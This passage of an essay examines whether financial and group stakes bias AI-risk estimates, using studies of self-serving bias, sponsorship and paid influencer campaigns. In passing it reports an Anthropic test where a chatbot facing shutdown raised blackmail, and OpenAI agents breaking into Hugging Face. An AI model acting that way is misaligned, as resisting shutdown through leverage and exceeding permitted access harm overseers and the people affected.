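In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Before negotiating, each participant guessed how much a real judge, who had read the same material, had awarded the motorcyclist. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus, so participants had a reason to be accurate. The experimenters gave the driver $10, with each $1 representing $10,000 in the case, and the pair had 30 minutes to agree on how much of it to pay the motorcyclist. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and both sides paid legal fees.

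Some participants learned their roles before reading the testimony, and others only after making their guesses. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. Pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often. According to Autor, the roles no longer seemed to matter once the researchers controlled for differences in how the two sides saw the case, which fits the theory that the roles worked by changing what people believed.

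Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated as usual, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants', more than a fifth of the sum claimed. In the other 23 pairs, the researchers first asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap was $4,676. About a third of the ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 who had listed weaknesses.

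The researchers concluded that listing weaknesses eliminated the self-serving bias. That conclusion is too strong for 23 pairs, because the standard error was $6,091 and a true gap of $15,000 would also fit the result. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune, much as people do in studies of the bias blind spot.

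The size of the original effect is also uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in a laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, and this was explained by each side weighing the legal arguments in its own favour. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and in one of their statistical analyses, no effect was more credible than an effect. They still call the replication successful, which is fair regarding the direction of the effect.

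The netting claim depends on whether the two sides' errors cancelled. We can't tell that from the gap alone, just as we couldn't from the gap between the two estate agents' valuations. But Babcock and colleagues say that in their series of experiments with assigned roles, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice defendants'. The table shows what the averages would have been among the 26 ordinary pairs of 1998 if plaintiffs' guesses were 2 or 1.8 times as high as defendants'.

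| | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' average guess | $21,800 | $27,200 |
| Plaintiffs' average guess | $43,600 | $49,000 |
| Midpoint | $32,700 | $38,100 |
| Judge's award | $30,560 | $30,560 |

The midpoint is closer to the award than either side's guess if the ratio is 2, but if the ratio is 1.8, the midpoint is $7,500 too high and a listener would have done better to believe the defendants. Landeo (2009) also found a sign of unequal bias in a negotiation experiment with assigned roles. The results suggested that only plaintiffs were biased in how they revised their beliefs about a company's negligence.

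Real lawsuits are harder to interpret but involve large sums. Kiser, Asher and McShane, in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied 2,054 cases in which the parties rejected each other's offers and let someone else decide. They counted an error when a side rejected an offer that was better than the result it eventually got. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that plaintiffs erred in 61 percent of cases, at an average cost of $43,100 per error, and defendants in only 24 percent, at an average cost of $1,140,000. Spread over all the cases, that is about $26,000 per case for plaintiffs and $274,000 for defendants. Which side did worse therefore depends on whether one counts the errors or adds up their cost.

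Some of these errors probably have nothing to do with bias. A plaintiff who turns down a $50,000 settlement can lose that sum and some fees, while a defendant who refuses to pay it may face an award of millions, so even an unbiased defendant would sometimes make a very expensive mistake. The cases also include only disputes that the parties failed to settle, so they may not represent disputes in general.

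### Experts who thought one side had hired them

Most participants in the bargaining experiments were students. Forensic psychologists, who assess offenders for the courts, are a closer comparison with AI researchers because they are experts with a professional duty to be objective. But lawyers look for experts likely to support their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. Opposing experts would therefore disagree even if being hired changed nobody's opinion.

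To remove this selection effect, Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid more than 100 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files, in an experiment published in 2013. They deceived some into believing that they were working for the prosecution, and others into believing that they were working for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference for any one offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the average prosecution expert gave that offender a higher score than about 80 percent of the defence experts did.

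The effect depended on how much the experts had to use their own judgement. One of the two scoring systems, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, requires them to decide, for example, whether an offender is "superficially charming". According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013), a blog post about the experiment, the effect was stronger on this checklist. On the other system, which is less subjective, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. People who estimate the chance of extinction have no scoring manual, so a stake could influence them even more.

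The same pattern appears in real hearings. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) cites a finding that, when the state wanted to confine sex offenders it considered dangerous, its experts gave them much higher psychopathy scores than defence experts did. Palo Alto University puts the agreement between opposing experts in such trials at 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement. In these cases, the lawyers' choice of experts could have added to any bias that came from being hired.

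Murrie's result is also only a gap between the two groups, so it doesn't show whether both shifted equally or only one did. Scores from similar experts hired by neither side would help to settle this, but the AI dispute has few such people.

### When a company pays for the study

Medicine has more neutral comparisons. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to have results that favoured the product. If 60 percent of the other studies had favourable results, for example, about 76 percent of the sponsored ones would. In the cancer drug comparison that Goldman cites, company-sponsored studies were about 1.5 times as likely as non-profit ones to avoid an unfavourable conclusion.

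As in Goldman's example, the companies may have picked promising drugs to test. But Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in unsponsored ones, with a ratio of 0.83. Picking promising drugs can't easily explain that, because it would improve the results without giving anyone a reason to misdescribe them. However, this finding comes from only six papers, and the range of uncertainty runs almost to 1, which would mean no difference.

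A sponsor can also influence a study through the question it asks, the design, the analysis and the choice of which results to report (Medical Xpress, 2017). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias can't fully explain the difference between sponsored and independent research. So a listener who examined a study's methods and found nothing wrong would still have some reason to discount it, but she would not know by how much. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the reviewers could not combine nineteen papers on the size of the drugs' effects because the papers reported their data too differently.

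Funding can slant a whole field without changing any researcher's opinion. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies support earnest researchers whose work already suits the companies' interests. Such research can be sound and still mislead the public. If a social media company pays for studies of how users' attitudes contribute to the harm they suffer, people may come to think less about the product's role. A donor who funds only researchers who fear AI could likewise slant the field in the other direction. Discounting each researcher's testimony would not correct the slant, because the researchers themselves may not be biased.

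### Loyalty without money

Many pessimists believe they are trying to save lives, and many optimists think AI will cure diseases or end poverty. Good causes like these can distort judgement too. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) cites a 1975 study in which liberal psychologists rated a manuscript as better and more publishable when its results favoured a leftist group. In a 1985 study, ethics boards approved fewer research proposals that hypothesized discrimination against white men than against ethnic minorities. These judgements brought the psychologists and the boards no obvious financial benefit.

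Even a side that people did not choose can have this effect. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of a moot court competition that randomly assigned first-year law students to argue one side of a closely balanced appeal. On average, students on each side came to believe that the merits favoured their own side. In a 1954 experiment, students at Princeton and Dartmouth watched a football game between their universities, and each group counted fewer offences by its own team than the other group did.

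These studies support Barnett's claim that loyalty to a group can sway people even when no one is paying them. They don't show that loyalty matters more than money, because none of them compared the two.

### Liberals, conservatives and false equivalence

The closest parallel to the AI dispute may be an argument among psychologists over whether liberals and conservatives are equally biased. Peter Ditto and his colleagues combined 51 experiments on topics including gun control, abortion and global warming. In each experiment, people judged nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. Both groups found the information more convincing when it supported their politics, and neither showed this tendency more strongly.

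Jonathan Baron and John Jost called the result a false equivalence. They argued that researchers had picked topics likely to produce equal bias, that the experiments measured rational belief rather than bias, and that social psychologists were under pressure to treat liberals and conservatives as equally irrational. They also thought liberal beliefs were closer to the facts.

Ditto and his colleagues answered that most of the experimenters had not been comparing the two sides, so they had little reason to select topics for that purpose. Many had not reported separate results for liberals and conservatives. But Ditto agrees that a fair comparison requires both sides to have similar motives and equal opportunities to show bias. The result is therefore evidence that people with similar stakes in opposite conclusions tend to be similarly biased. It doesn't show whether the founders of an AI company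 and the staff of a nonprofit have similar stakes.

The objection about rational belief is harder to answer, because even an unbiased person can rate a study higher when it agrees with him. Suppose a study has a 70 percent chance of being sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and otherwise its result is a coin toss. The study finds that AI risk is high. A pessimist who already thought this 80 percent likely should now consider the study 79 percent likely to be sound, while an optimist who thought it 20 percent likely should put that chance at only 48 percent.

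Ditto replies that people should also judge a study by independent standards, such as its methods, or nothing could ever change their minds. He and his colleagues left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions after reading something new. Some of the remaining results are very hard to defend as rational. For example, people were more likely to accept the same ambiguous mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it was for their own candidate. When Ditto's team described four kinds of result to 401 Americans, more than 90 percent called each one biased. The survey shows that calling these results biased fits ordinary usage, but it can't show what a rational reader should do. Prior beliefs probably explain some of the difference in how people judge scientific studies, and much less of the difference in how they judge ballots.

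Ditto concedes that some researchers may be more comfortable finding that two groups are equivalent, and says this would be as harmful as a bias towards either group. Commentators on the AI dispute may feel the same attraction, since calling both camps equally compromised sounds fair and offends neither more than the other.

Even if both sides were equally biased, the truth need not lie halfway between them. Suppose there are four equally good studies of AI risk. Three double the odds of a catastrophe and one halves them, so a reader who starts from even odds should end up at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A pessimist and an optimist each ignore the studies they dislike. The pessimist reaches 8 to 1, or 89 percent, and the optimist reaches 1 to 2, or 33 percent. The optimist's odds are wrong by a factor of eight and the pessimist's by a factor of two. Averaging their log-odds gives 67 percent, which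 is still too low. If three of the four studies had been reassuring, the pessimist would have made the larger error.

Ditto's team did not try to measure which side's beliefs were more accurate, and they argue that a belief's accuracy is weak evidence about the psychological process behind it. That is a good reason for psychologists to study bias separately from accuracy. But a listener who wants to know how dangerous AI is cares mainly about accuracy, so Baron and Jost's complaint matters more for her than for the psychologists' experiments.

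### Does a larger stake produce a larger bias?

None of these studies shows how the size of the bias depends on the size of the stake. The laboratory evidence suggests that very small stakes can be enough to bias judgement. The people in the 1995 experiment were bargaining over $10, and Babcock and colleagues found no sign that it mattered whether students negotiated for money or for course points. Bias probably doesn't grow in proportion to money, since a founder with millions of dollars at stake would then be unable to form any sensible opinion about his business. It seems more likely that taking a side produces much of the bias and that extra money adds less and less, but these experiments didn't test this.

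Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which students played prosecutors or defence lawyers and could earn €100 by correctly predicting the court's ruling. The reward did not reduce the bias from their roles. This fits the view that people in such roles sincerely believe what they say, because anyone merely exaggerating would have had good reason to stop.

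Larger stakes may make bias harder to correct. Listing weaknesses reduced overconfidence in students but not in practising lawyers working on actual cases. The researchers suggested that the lawyers might have resisted the exercise because they were more invested in the outcome. Other explanations are possible, since practising lawyers also differ from students in experience and have clients to satisfy.

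The same stake can also affect some people's judgement more than others'. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students to represent one side of a simulated injury case. Students with a strong need for clear answers showed more bias than students who were comfortable with ambiguity. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in students' predictions of the judge's decision, even among those who disliked ambiguity. It did not reduce the bias in their opinions of a fair settlement.

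This means that equal stakes would not guarantee that the two camps' biases cancel out. If one camp attracted more people who dislike uncertainty, its members could be more biased even if both camps had the same money and standing at stake. Nobody knows whether either camp attracts more of them, though a person who needs a clear answer about AI could find one in "it will kill us all" or in "it's only a tool".

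### Whether listeners discount correctly

Disclosure rules assume that listeners will make good use of the facts about a speaker's interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen signatories of an article on AI policy had undisclosed ties to businesses that regulation might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Knowing about these ties might have led a policymaker to interpret the article very differently, as the paper argues, but not necessarily more accurately.

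Medical reviewers have long known about drug companies' interests, but Lisa Bero, who worked on the review with Lundh, told Medical Xpress that there were no standard tools or validated criteria that counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias. In Babcock's experiments, participants who learned about self-serving bias applied the lesson to their opponents but not to themselves. A committed pessimist or optimist who reads about conflicts of interest could likewise discount only the other camp's claims.

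Speakers can also adjust to being discounted. Suppose a campaigner believes the risk is 5 percent but wants the public to believe it is 10 percent. If nobody discounts what he says, he says 10 percent. If he has to disclose his job and expects listeners to halve the odds, he can say 18 percent, and they will still believe 10 percent. An honest colleague with the same job and belief says 5 percent, and listeners reduce it to 2.6 percent. Disclosure has not stopped the exaggeration, and it has made the honest testimony misleading. An optimist playing down the risk could respond to disclosure in the same way.

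This doesn't make secrecy better. If nobody had known about the campaigner's job, the public would still have believed 10 percent, and journalists would have had less reason to check his claims. But a listener can't learn from disclosure alone how much speakers with that stake exaggerate.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

In the lawsuit experiments, researchers could compare people's guesses with a real award. An estimate of extinction risk can't be checked this way, and the person making it also has to choose which evidence is relevant. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study that shows how interests could affect this choice. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania named the districts they considered comparable to their own, and their choices tended to suit their side in pay negotiations. Autor points out that the negotiators may have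 answered strategically and that this was not an experiment.

The sceptics and concerned participants whom Rosenberg and Karger brought together also started from different comparisons, either of which could be reasonable. Someone with a stake can favour one comparison without misreporting any facts, so a listener who checks the facts will not notice.

It is also unclear how to convert the measured effects into probabilities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 1,321 AI researchers. Their answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent. The largest gap that taking a side produced between Murrie's experts was 0.85 standard deviations. If it moved AI researchers that far apart, their estimates would differ by about 20 points. That is most of the 25 points that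 initially separated Rosenberg's two groups.

Babcock's experiments suggest a much smaller role for bias, if the ratio between the two sides' estimates is what carries over. Plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. If being on opposing sides of the AI dispute likewise separated people's odds by a factor of two, split equally between the camps on the log-odds scale, removing that distortion would lower the concerned group's estimate from 25 percent to 19 percent and raise the sceptics' from 0.1 percent to 0.14 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement would remain.

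If the same ratio applied, the discounts in the earlier log-odds example would be far too large. A bias spread of 3 allows for speakers who distort the odds by a factor of 20, whereas a factor of two between the camps means that each distorts them by a factor of about 1.4. A listener who started at 1 percent and allowed for distortions of the smaller size would end up at 2.5 percent, the same as if she had trusted both speakers completely.

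Neither translation is clearly right. No guess in the lawsuit was likely to exceed the $100,000 claimed, so the two sides' guesses could not differ by anything like a factor of 250. In the AI dispute, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates ranging from a confident 0 percent for Yann LeCun to almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky, and an estimate of 0 can't be placed on a log-odds scale. Researchers could measure the effect more directly by randomly assigning forecasters to argue one side of questions about AI that will have answers within a year or two. They could then compare the forecasts from both sides, and from a group with no side, with what happened.

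## How talk of motives on both sides misleads

Nobody has measured how much conflicts of interest affect estimates of AI risk, so people who discuss each side's motives can draw almost any conclusion they like. People in both camps make bad inferences, which are persuasive because each resembles a good one.

### Treating two stakes as equal stakes

People who attributed climate scepticism to oil money often heard in reply that climate scientists depend on research grants. Joanne Nova, an Australian climate sceptic, quantified this reply in *Climate Money* (2009). She counted more than $79 billion of US government spending on climate since 1989 and compared it with $23 million that ExxonMobil had paid to sceptics.

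Her larger figure covers foreign aid, tax breaks and new technology as well as science, while the smaller one covers only one company's donations. Comparing the $79 billion with ExxonMobil's profits, which were about $45 billion in 2008 alone, would have given readers a very different impression. But none of these sums measures either side's stake. For climate scientists, the stake is what they would lose by reporting that warming is harmless. Their grants pay for salaries and computing whatever they find, and a scientist who overturned the accepted view with good evidence would become famous. An oil company, by contrast, can expect to sell less oil if governments act on the warnings.

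Nova had a point that the field as a whole has a stake, since governments would probably spend less on climate research if warming turned out to be harmless. Goldman thought biases shared across a field were especially serious. This is a good reason to ask how large the effect is, but it doesn't show that the scientists' stake matches the oil companies' or that the two groups' errors cancel.

*False balance* is the similar mistake of treating two positions equally when the evidence for them is unequal. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied a sample of 636 articles about global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent of the coverage gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Another 35 percent presented both views but emphasized the human contribution.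 About 6 percent presented only the human contribution, and about 6 percent emphasized doubts about it.

Reporters had a sensible motive for balance, since most could not judge the science themselves. But suppose 95 of 100 experts think a claim is 90 percent likely to be true, and the other five think it is 10 percent likely. The average estimate is 86 percent. A reader of an article that quotes one expert from each group, who gives them equal weight, will end up at 50 percent.

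The Boykoffs could compare newspapers with the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The AI dispute has no accepted equivalent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Yet about half the researchers who answered the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Both statements could be true, because a danger can be serious without being imminent. But whether a journalist treated pessimists as a fringe would probably depend on which of the two they had read. So it isn't clear that giving the two camps equal space is false balance, though it is still a mistake to call their stakes equal without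 measuring them.

### Moving from distrust to reassurance

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued on Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as people who saw the first printing presses could not have predicted their effects. He considered extinction from AI one distant possibility among many. Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that this was the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, and argued that having no idea what it would do would be a poor reason not to worry.

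Cowen's argument was better than this summary of it. He thought the unusually stable period Americans had lived through was ending anyway, so they could not choose to keep things as they were. In his view, if they stopped developing AI, they would still face an unpredictable future, perhaps with China in the lead, and would lose large benefits, including help against other dangers to humanity.

That is a case for accepting a risk, and someone could agree with it and still think AI might kill everyone. It also depends on how large the risk is, which can't be worked out from Cowen's uncertainty. Benefits that justify a 1 percent chance of extinction might not justify a 30 percent chance. Alexander's objection is therefore a fair criticism of anyone who treats uncertainty as reassurance, but it doesn't answer Cowen's point that stopping has risks too.

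Talk of motives can lead to the same fallacy by making every forecast seem worthless. Suppose two inspectors disagree about whether a bridge is safe. The contractor who built it has paid one of them, and a rival who hopes to replace it has paid the other. A lorry driver who learns about the payments knows no more about the bridge than before. To decide whether to cross, she needs to know how often such bridges collapse and how dangerous the detour is. Likewise, a listener who dismisses both sides of the AI dispute returns to her prior estimate of the risk, which may be far from zero.

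Alexander argued that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone who gives a different figure needs a specific reason. This rule can't settle how large the risk from AI is, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who is totally uncertain would give extinction a probability of one half if the only other outcome is survival, but one third if survival with AI in control and survival with humans in control count as separate outcomes.

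One reader commenting on the dispute at Astral Codex Ten described "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes there is no risk until someone proves there is, and the other assumes there is one until someone proves there isn't. Another gave a reason to doubt the risk that didn't rely on uncertainty. Humans dominate other animals, the reader argued, but chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and still couldn't easily control or destroy the mice around them. The comparison may be a poor guide to AI, but unlike a bare appeal to ignorance, it gives people a specific claim to discuss.

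The opposite inference, that doom is certain because a reassurance has been discredited, fails for the same reason. In the earlier example, the reassurance from an executive whose job includes calming the public had a likelihood ratio of 0.74, which would lower a listener's estimate from 10 percent to 7.6 percent. If she then decides that he would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, she should go back to 10 percent, but his stake gives her no reason to go higher.

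A listener would have reason to raise her estimate of the risk if she learned that an AI executive had seen evidence of danger and hidden it, as tobacco companies did. She needs evidence of that kind before she treats his reassurance as a sign of danger, and a list of his shareholdings isn't enough.

### Answering a charge with a counter-charge

Philosophers usually treat the reply "you do it too", or *tu quoque*, as a fallacy, but it is sometimes a good answer. When Nick Laing said he couldn't read the Mechanize founders' essay in good faith because of their business, Yarrow Bouchard was right to point out that MIRI's leaders also had money at stake. Laing was discounting one side's argument because of its financial interest, and a listener can't fairly do that without considering the other side's interest too.

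Thomas Kwa and others also pointed to the other side's interests when they replied that the founders of Mechanize stood to gain far more. Their reply was relevant to which side had the larger stake, but it would have been an evasion if a MIRI donor had asked whether Yudkowsky's salary had affected his forecasts. The donor would need an answer even if Mechanize had never existed. Yudkowsky did address that question by describing how he had kept his job through two changes of mission.

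The log-odds example shows how a successful tu quoque changes an estimate. The listener with a prior of 1 percent heard a pessimist say 50 percent and an optimist say 0.1 percent. If she gives the pessimist a bias spread of 3 and the optimist only 1, she arrives at 0.5 percent. If the pessimist then persuades her that the optimist has just as large a stake, she raises the optimist's bias spread to 3, and her estimate rises to 1.4 percent. The pessimist has corrected an unfair comparison by making her trust the optimist less, but she finds him no more reliable than before.

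Some counter-charges don't even correct a comparison of the two sides' motives. In WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, wealthy technology investors respond to local campaigns against data centres by suggesting that China funds them. One fund manager said on a podcast that it was "starting to feel or seem like" there might be a Chinese-funded campaign. WNYC found that the investors had no evidence linking their projects' opponents to China, although it did not rule out Chinese influence on the wider debate. A resident who asks whether a data centre will raise her electricity bill deserves an answer, whoever printed her leaflet. The investors, who have money in these projects, have instead shifted the discussion to who funds her.

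One can answer a charge about motives without making another. Critics say that AI companies use warnings as marketing. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi answers that the companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried feel they have to resign before they can speak. He argues that if the warnings were marketing, the companies would encourage such talk.

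This is the right kind of reply because it concerns how the accused behave, which other people can check. The evidence is mixed. Evan Hubinger gave his warning while still at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda and Mary Phuong spoke publicly while working at Google DeepMind. Companies also restrict what their staff say about many subjects, so a company might welcome carefully worded warnings from its chief executive without wanting hundreds of employees to improvise their own.

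### Critics who place themselves outside every camp

Writers who question everyone else's motives can seem to have none of their own. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, divides people who warn about AI into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. Doomsayers fear extinction, reformers worry about present harms such as racist policing and low-paid data work, and warriors talk about national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders tell readers to look past the factions' claims and ask who would gain power.

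In some places they do this well. Besides accusing Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of self-interest, they point out that the regulations the two men proposed would be expensive to comply with, which would hurt start-ups more than large companies. They also point out that large US companies lobbied to exempt their own general-purpose systems from the strictest European rules. Readers can check these claims against the proposals.

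But Schneier and Sanders do not apply the title's accusation equally to all three factions. They describe leading doomsayers as "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits, and say that some warriors simply want money. They say many reformers are motivated by "insight into what it feels like to be on the wrong end" of biased algorithms, and they openly side with the reformers. Alexander had predicted this in *Caution On Bias Arguments*, writing that people would call a stake "insight" when their own side had it. The reformers may well have that insight, but they also compete with the doomsayers, since by the essay's account they want to turn regulators and advocates back towards present harms.

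Schneier and Sanders don't discuss what they themselves stand to gain. They propose a publicly run AI project to compete with private companies, and they later published a book about AI and democracy, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). Like most people who write about policy, they benefit when readers accept their account of the problem. These stakes are ordinary and probably small beside an AI founder's shares, and they don't make the proposal a bad one. They are still a reason to judge the two men's opinions of the factions by the same standard as the factions' opinions of AI.

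Writers who criticize every camp have incentives too. A writer in The Contrarian attacks both the AI companies and Yudkowsky, and argues that talk of what AI might decide to do distracts people from what its makers are already doing. This point is useful for deciding who should answer for OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and it holds whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 50. But the essay ends by asking readers to become paying subscribers. People who enjoy seeing AI companies and figures like Yudkowsky criticized are more likely to pay, just as people who fear extinction are more likely to donate to MIRI.

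Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the two opposing camps had polarized the field and drawn policymakers' attention away from AI's effects on civil rights. Her organization works on fairness and accountability, so it would gain if policymakers agreed with her. She may still be right, and her work puts her in a good position to notice if policymakers are neglecting civil rights.

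The omission is more serious in Jordan Schachtel's newsletter, The Dossier. One of its essays claims that two groups of "AI Doomers", the activists and companies such as Anthropic, both want to control the technology. It presents their opponents as simply wanting a free and open market. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies Schachtel as senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with undisclosed donors and links to David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. The essay doesn't mention this. It concedes that most of the people it criticizes are sincere. That weakens its case, because sincere people could be seeking control for the reason they give.

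Critics don't have to declare every friendship and book contract before criticizing other people's motives. But someone who offers to interpret the dispute for readers is also giving testimony, and readers can't judge how reliable it is from the claim "I belong to neither side."

### What sponsors paid influencers to say

*谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?"), a Chinese article published by 虎嗅网 in September 2026, claims that panic and enthusiasm about AI are produced the same way, with both sides paying ordinary-looking people to repeat prepared messages. It compares an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, with Build American AI, an industry-backed group that reportedly pays creators $5,000 a post and is backed by more than $140 million in political money.

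The article cites Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a large YouTube audience, who said that a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to tell viewers that AI would destroy humanity. The script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. The firm would not name its client, and she turned the offer down. Both sides buy posts, but that doesn't show that they spend similar amounts or pay for opposite answers to the same question. The $8 million is one campaign's budget, while the $140 million is a political fund that can pay for many things besides creators.

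A sound comparison requires knowing who paid, how much and for which words. Several sponsors on the pessimists' side have made some of this information public. The Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, said it paid for videos because its own YouTube channel had attracted only about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Manifund, which finances charitable projects, has also paid for videos about AI safety. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin and Abramovitch began to compare what such videos achieve for the money.

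Much of the evidence about the other side comes from outsiders. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to show that Build American AI had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit its 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Philip Dowdell of Model Republic followed tracking links in posts on X and concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, most of which were favourable to the industry. He connected the links to Urban Legend, a marketing company that reportedly pays for each click or sign-up. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most gave no sign of sponsorship. Technology companies also pay creators directly, and Aftermath repeats a report, from an unnamed source, of deals with Microsoft and Google worth $400,000 to $600,000.

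| Who paid | How much | For what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month planned | Media projects about AI safety | Its spokesman and application form |
| ControlAI | Not published | Videos warning about AI, including a SciShow episode | Its chief executive |
| Build American AI | $500,000 to $600,000 | Advertisements about beating China and keeping jobs | Google and Meta data |
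| Urban Legend's clients | Unknown total, paid by results | Links to mostly pro-industry articles | Tracking links |
| Microsoft and Google | $400,000 to $600,000 for creator deals | Partnerships lasting several months | One unnamed source |

The columns on money don't show which camp spends more on influencers, because two of the totals are missing and the others cover different activities. The evidence is also uneven in quality. Dowdell published his data, but Model Republic has ties to The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to account. He was also investigating campaigns that mostly helped the industry, and someone who looked as hard for hidden payments on the pessimists' side might find more offers like Hossenfelder's.

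The column on content is more informative. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI tells visitors that top experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", so its sponsorship money spreads a claim about the size of the danger. Dowdell found that the most common themes in the campaigns he traced were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the US government was right about selling chips to China. Neither claim bears on the chance of extinction, so a listener estimating that risk has little to discount. Some of the pessimists' money also goes to other subjects. 虎嗅网 describes a Future of Life Institute advertisement in which a mother talks about her child's suicide, which is an argument for regulating today's products.

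Sponsors sometimes leave creators free to choose their words. A Berkeley fellowship for about a dozen creators required 60 percent of their output over eight weeks to be about AI's effects on society, and a video about jobs counted as much as one about extinction. Hank Green, whose channel ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". His sponsored episode therefore can't be evidence that he fears extinction, though viewers can still check its facts. Green also said that the recent interviews on his personal channel, including one with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had no sponsor. A critic at fromjason.xyz attacks Green's AI videos for spreading rhetoric that helps a few companies. To show that a sponsor influenced a particular video, the critic would need to establish who paid for it.

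Creators can have a reason to exaggerate even when nobody sponsors them, and a list of sponsors wouldn't include it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one that flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

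Hidden sponsorship does most harm when listeners mistake one client for many independent people. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, then reads 80 posts mocking the warnings, each of which lowers the odds she gives catastrophe by 2 percent. Together the posts cut those odds to about a fifth of what they were, and her estimate falls to about 2 percent. If a single client paid for all 80, and the influencers would have posted the same thing whatever they believed, she should have stayed at 10 percent. The same calculation applies to 80 paid posts predicting catastrophe.

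### Questions to ask about such claims

Readers can use four questions to test other claims that both sides have self-interested motives. The answers here are for the claim that the two camps' paid campaigns come from the same machinery.

- Which of the three claims is the writer making? Similar methods on both sides give some support to parity, since they are a reason not to trust one camp's paid posts over the other's. They don't show that the messages cancel, as netting requires, or that unpaid researchers are worthless too, as dismissal does.
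- On what scale are the two sides supposed to be equal? They could be equal in dollars, in views, in what each speaker would lose by changing position, or in how far their estimates are wrong, whether in percentage points or in odds.
- What evidence is there of size? A published budget shows what a sponsor spent. It doesn't show how far the money moved anyone's judgement, for which a reader would need something like Murrie's experiment with forensic psychologists.
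- What estimate follows? Someone who put the risk at 10 percent before learning about the payments should be able to say what she thinks now. If she had never counted the paid posts as evidence, the answer is still 10 percent. If they had persuaded her to go up or down, she should undo that change, and a writer who tells her to feel calmer or more frightened than that needs a further argument.
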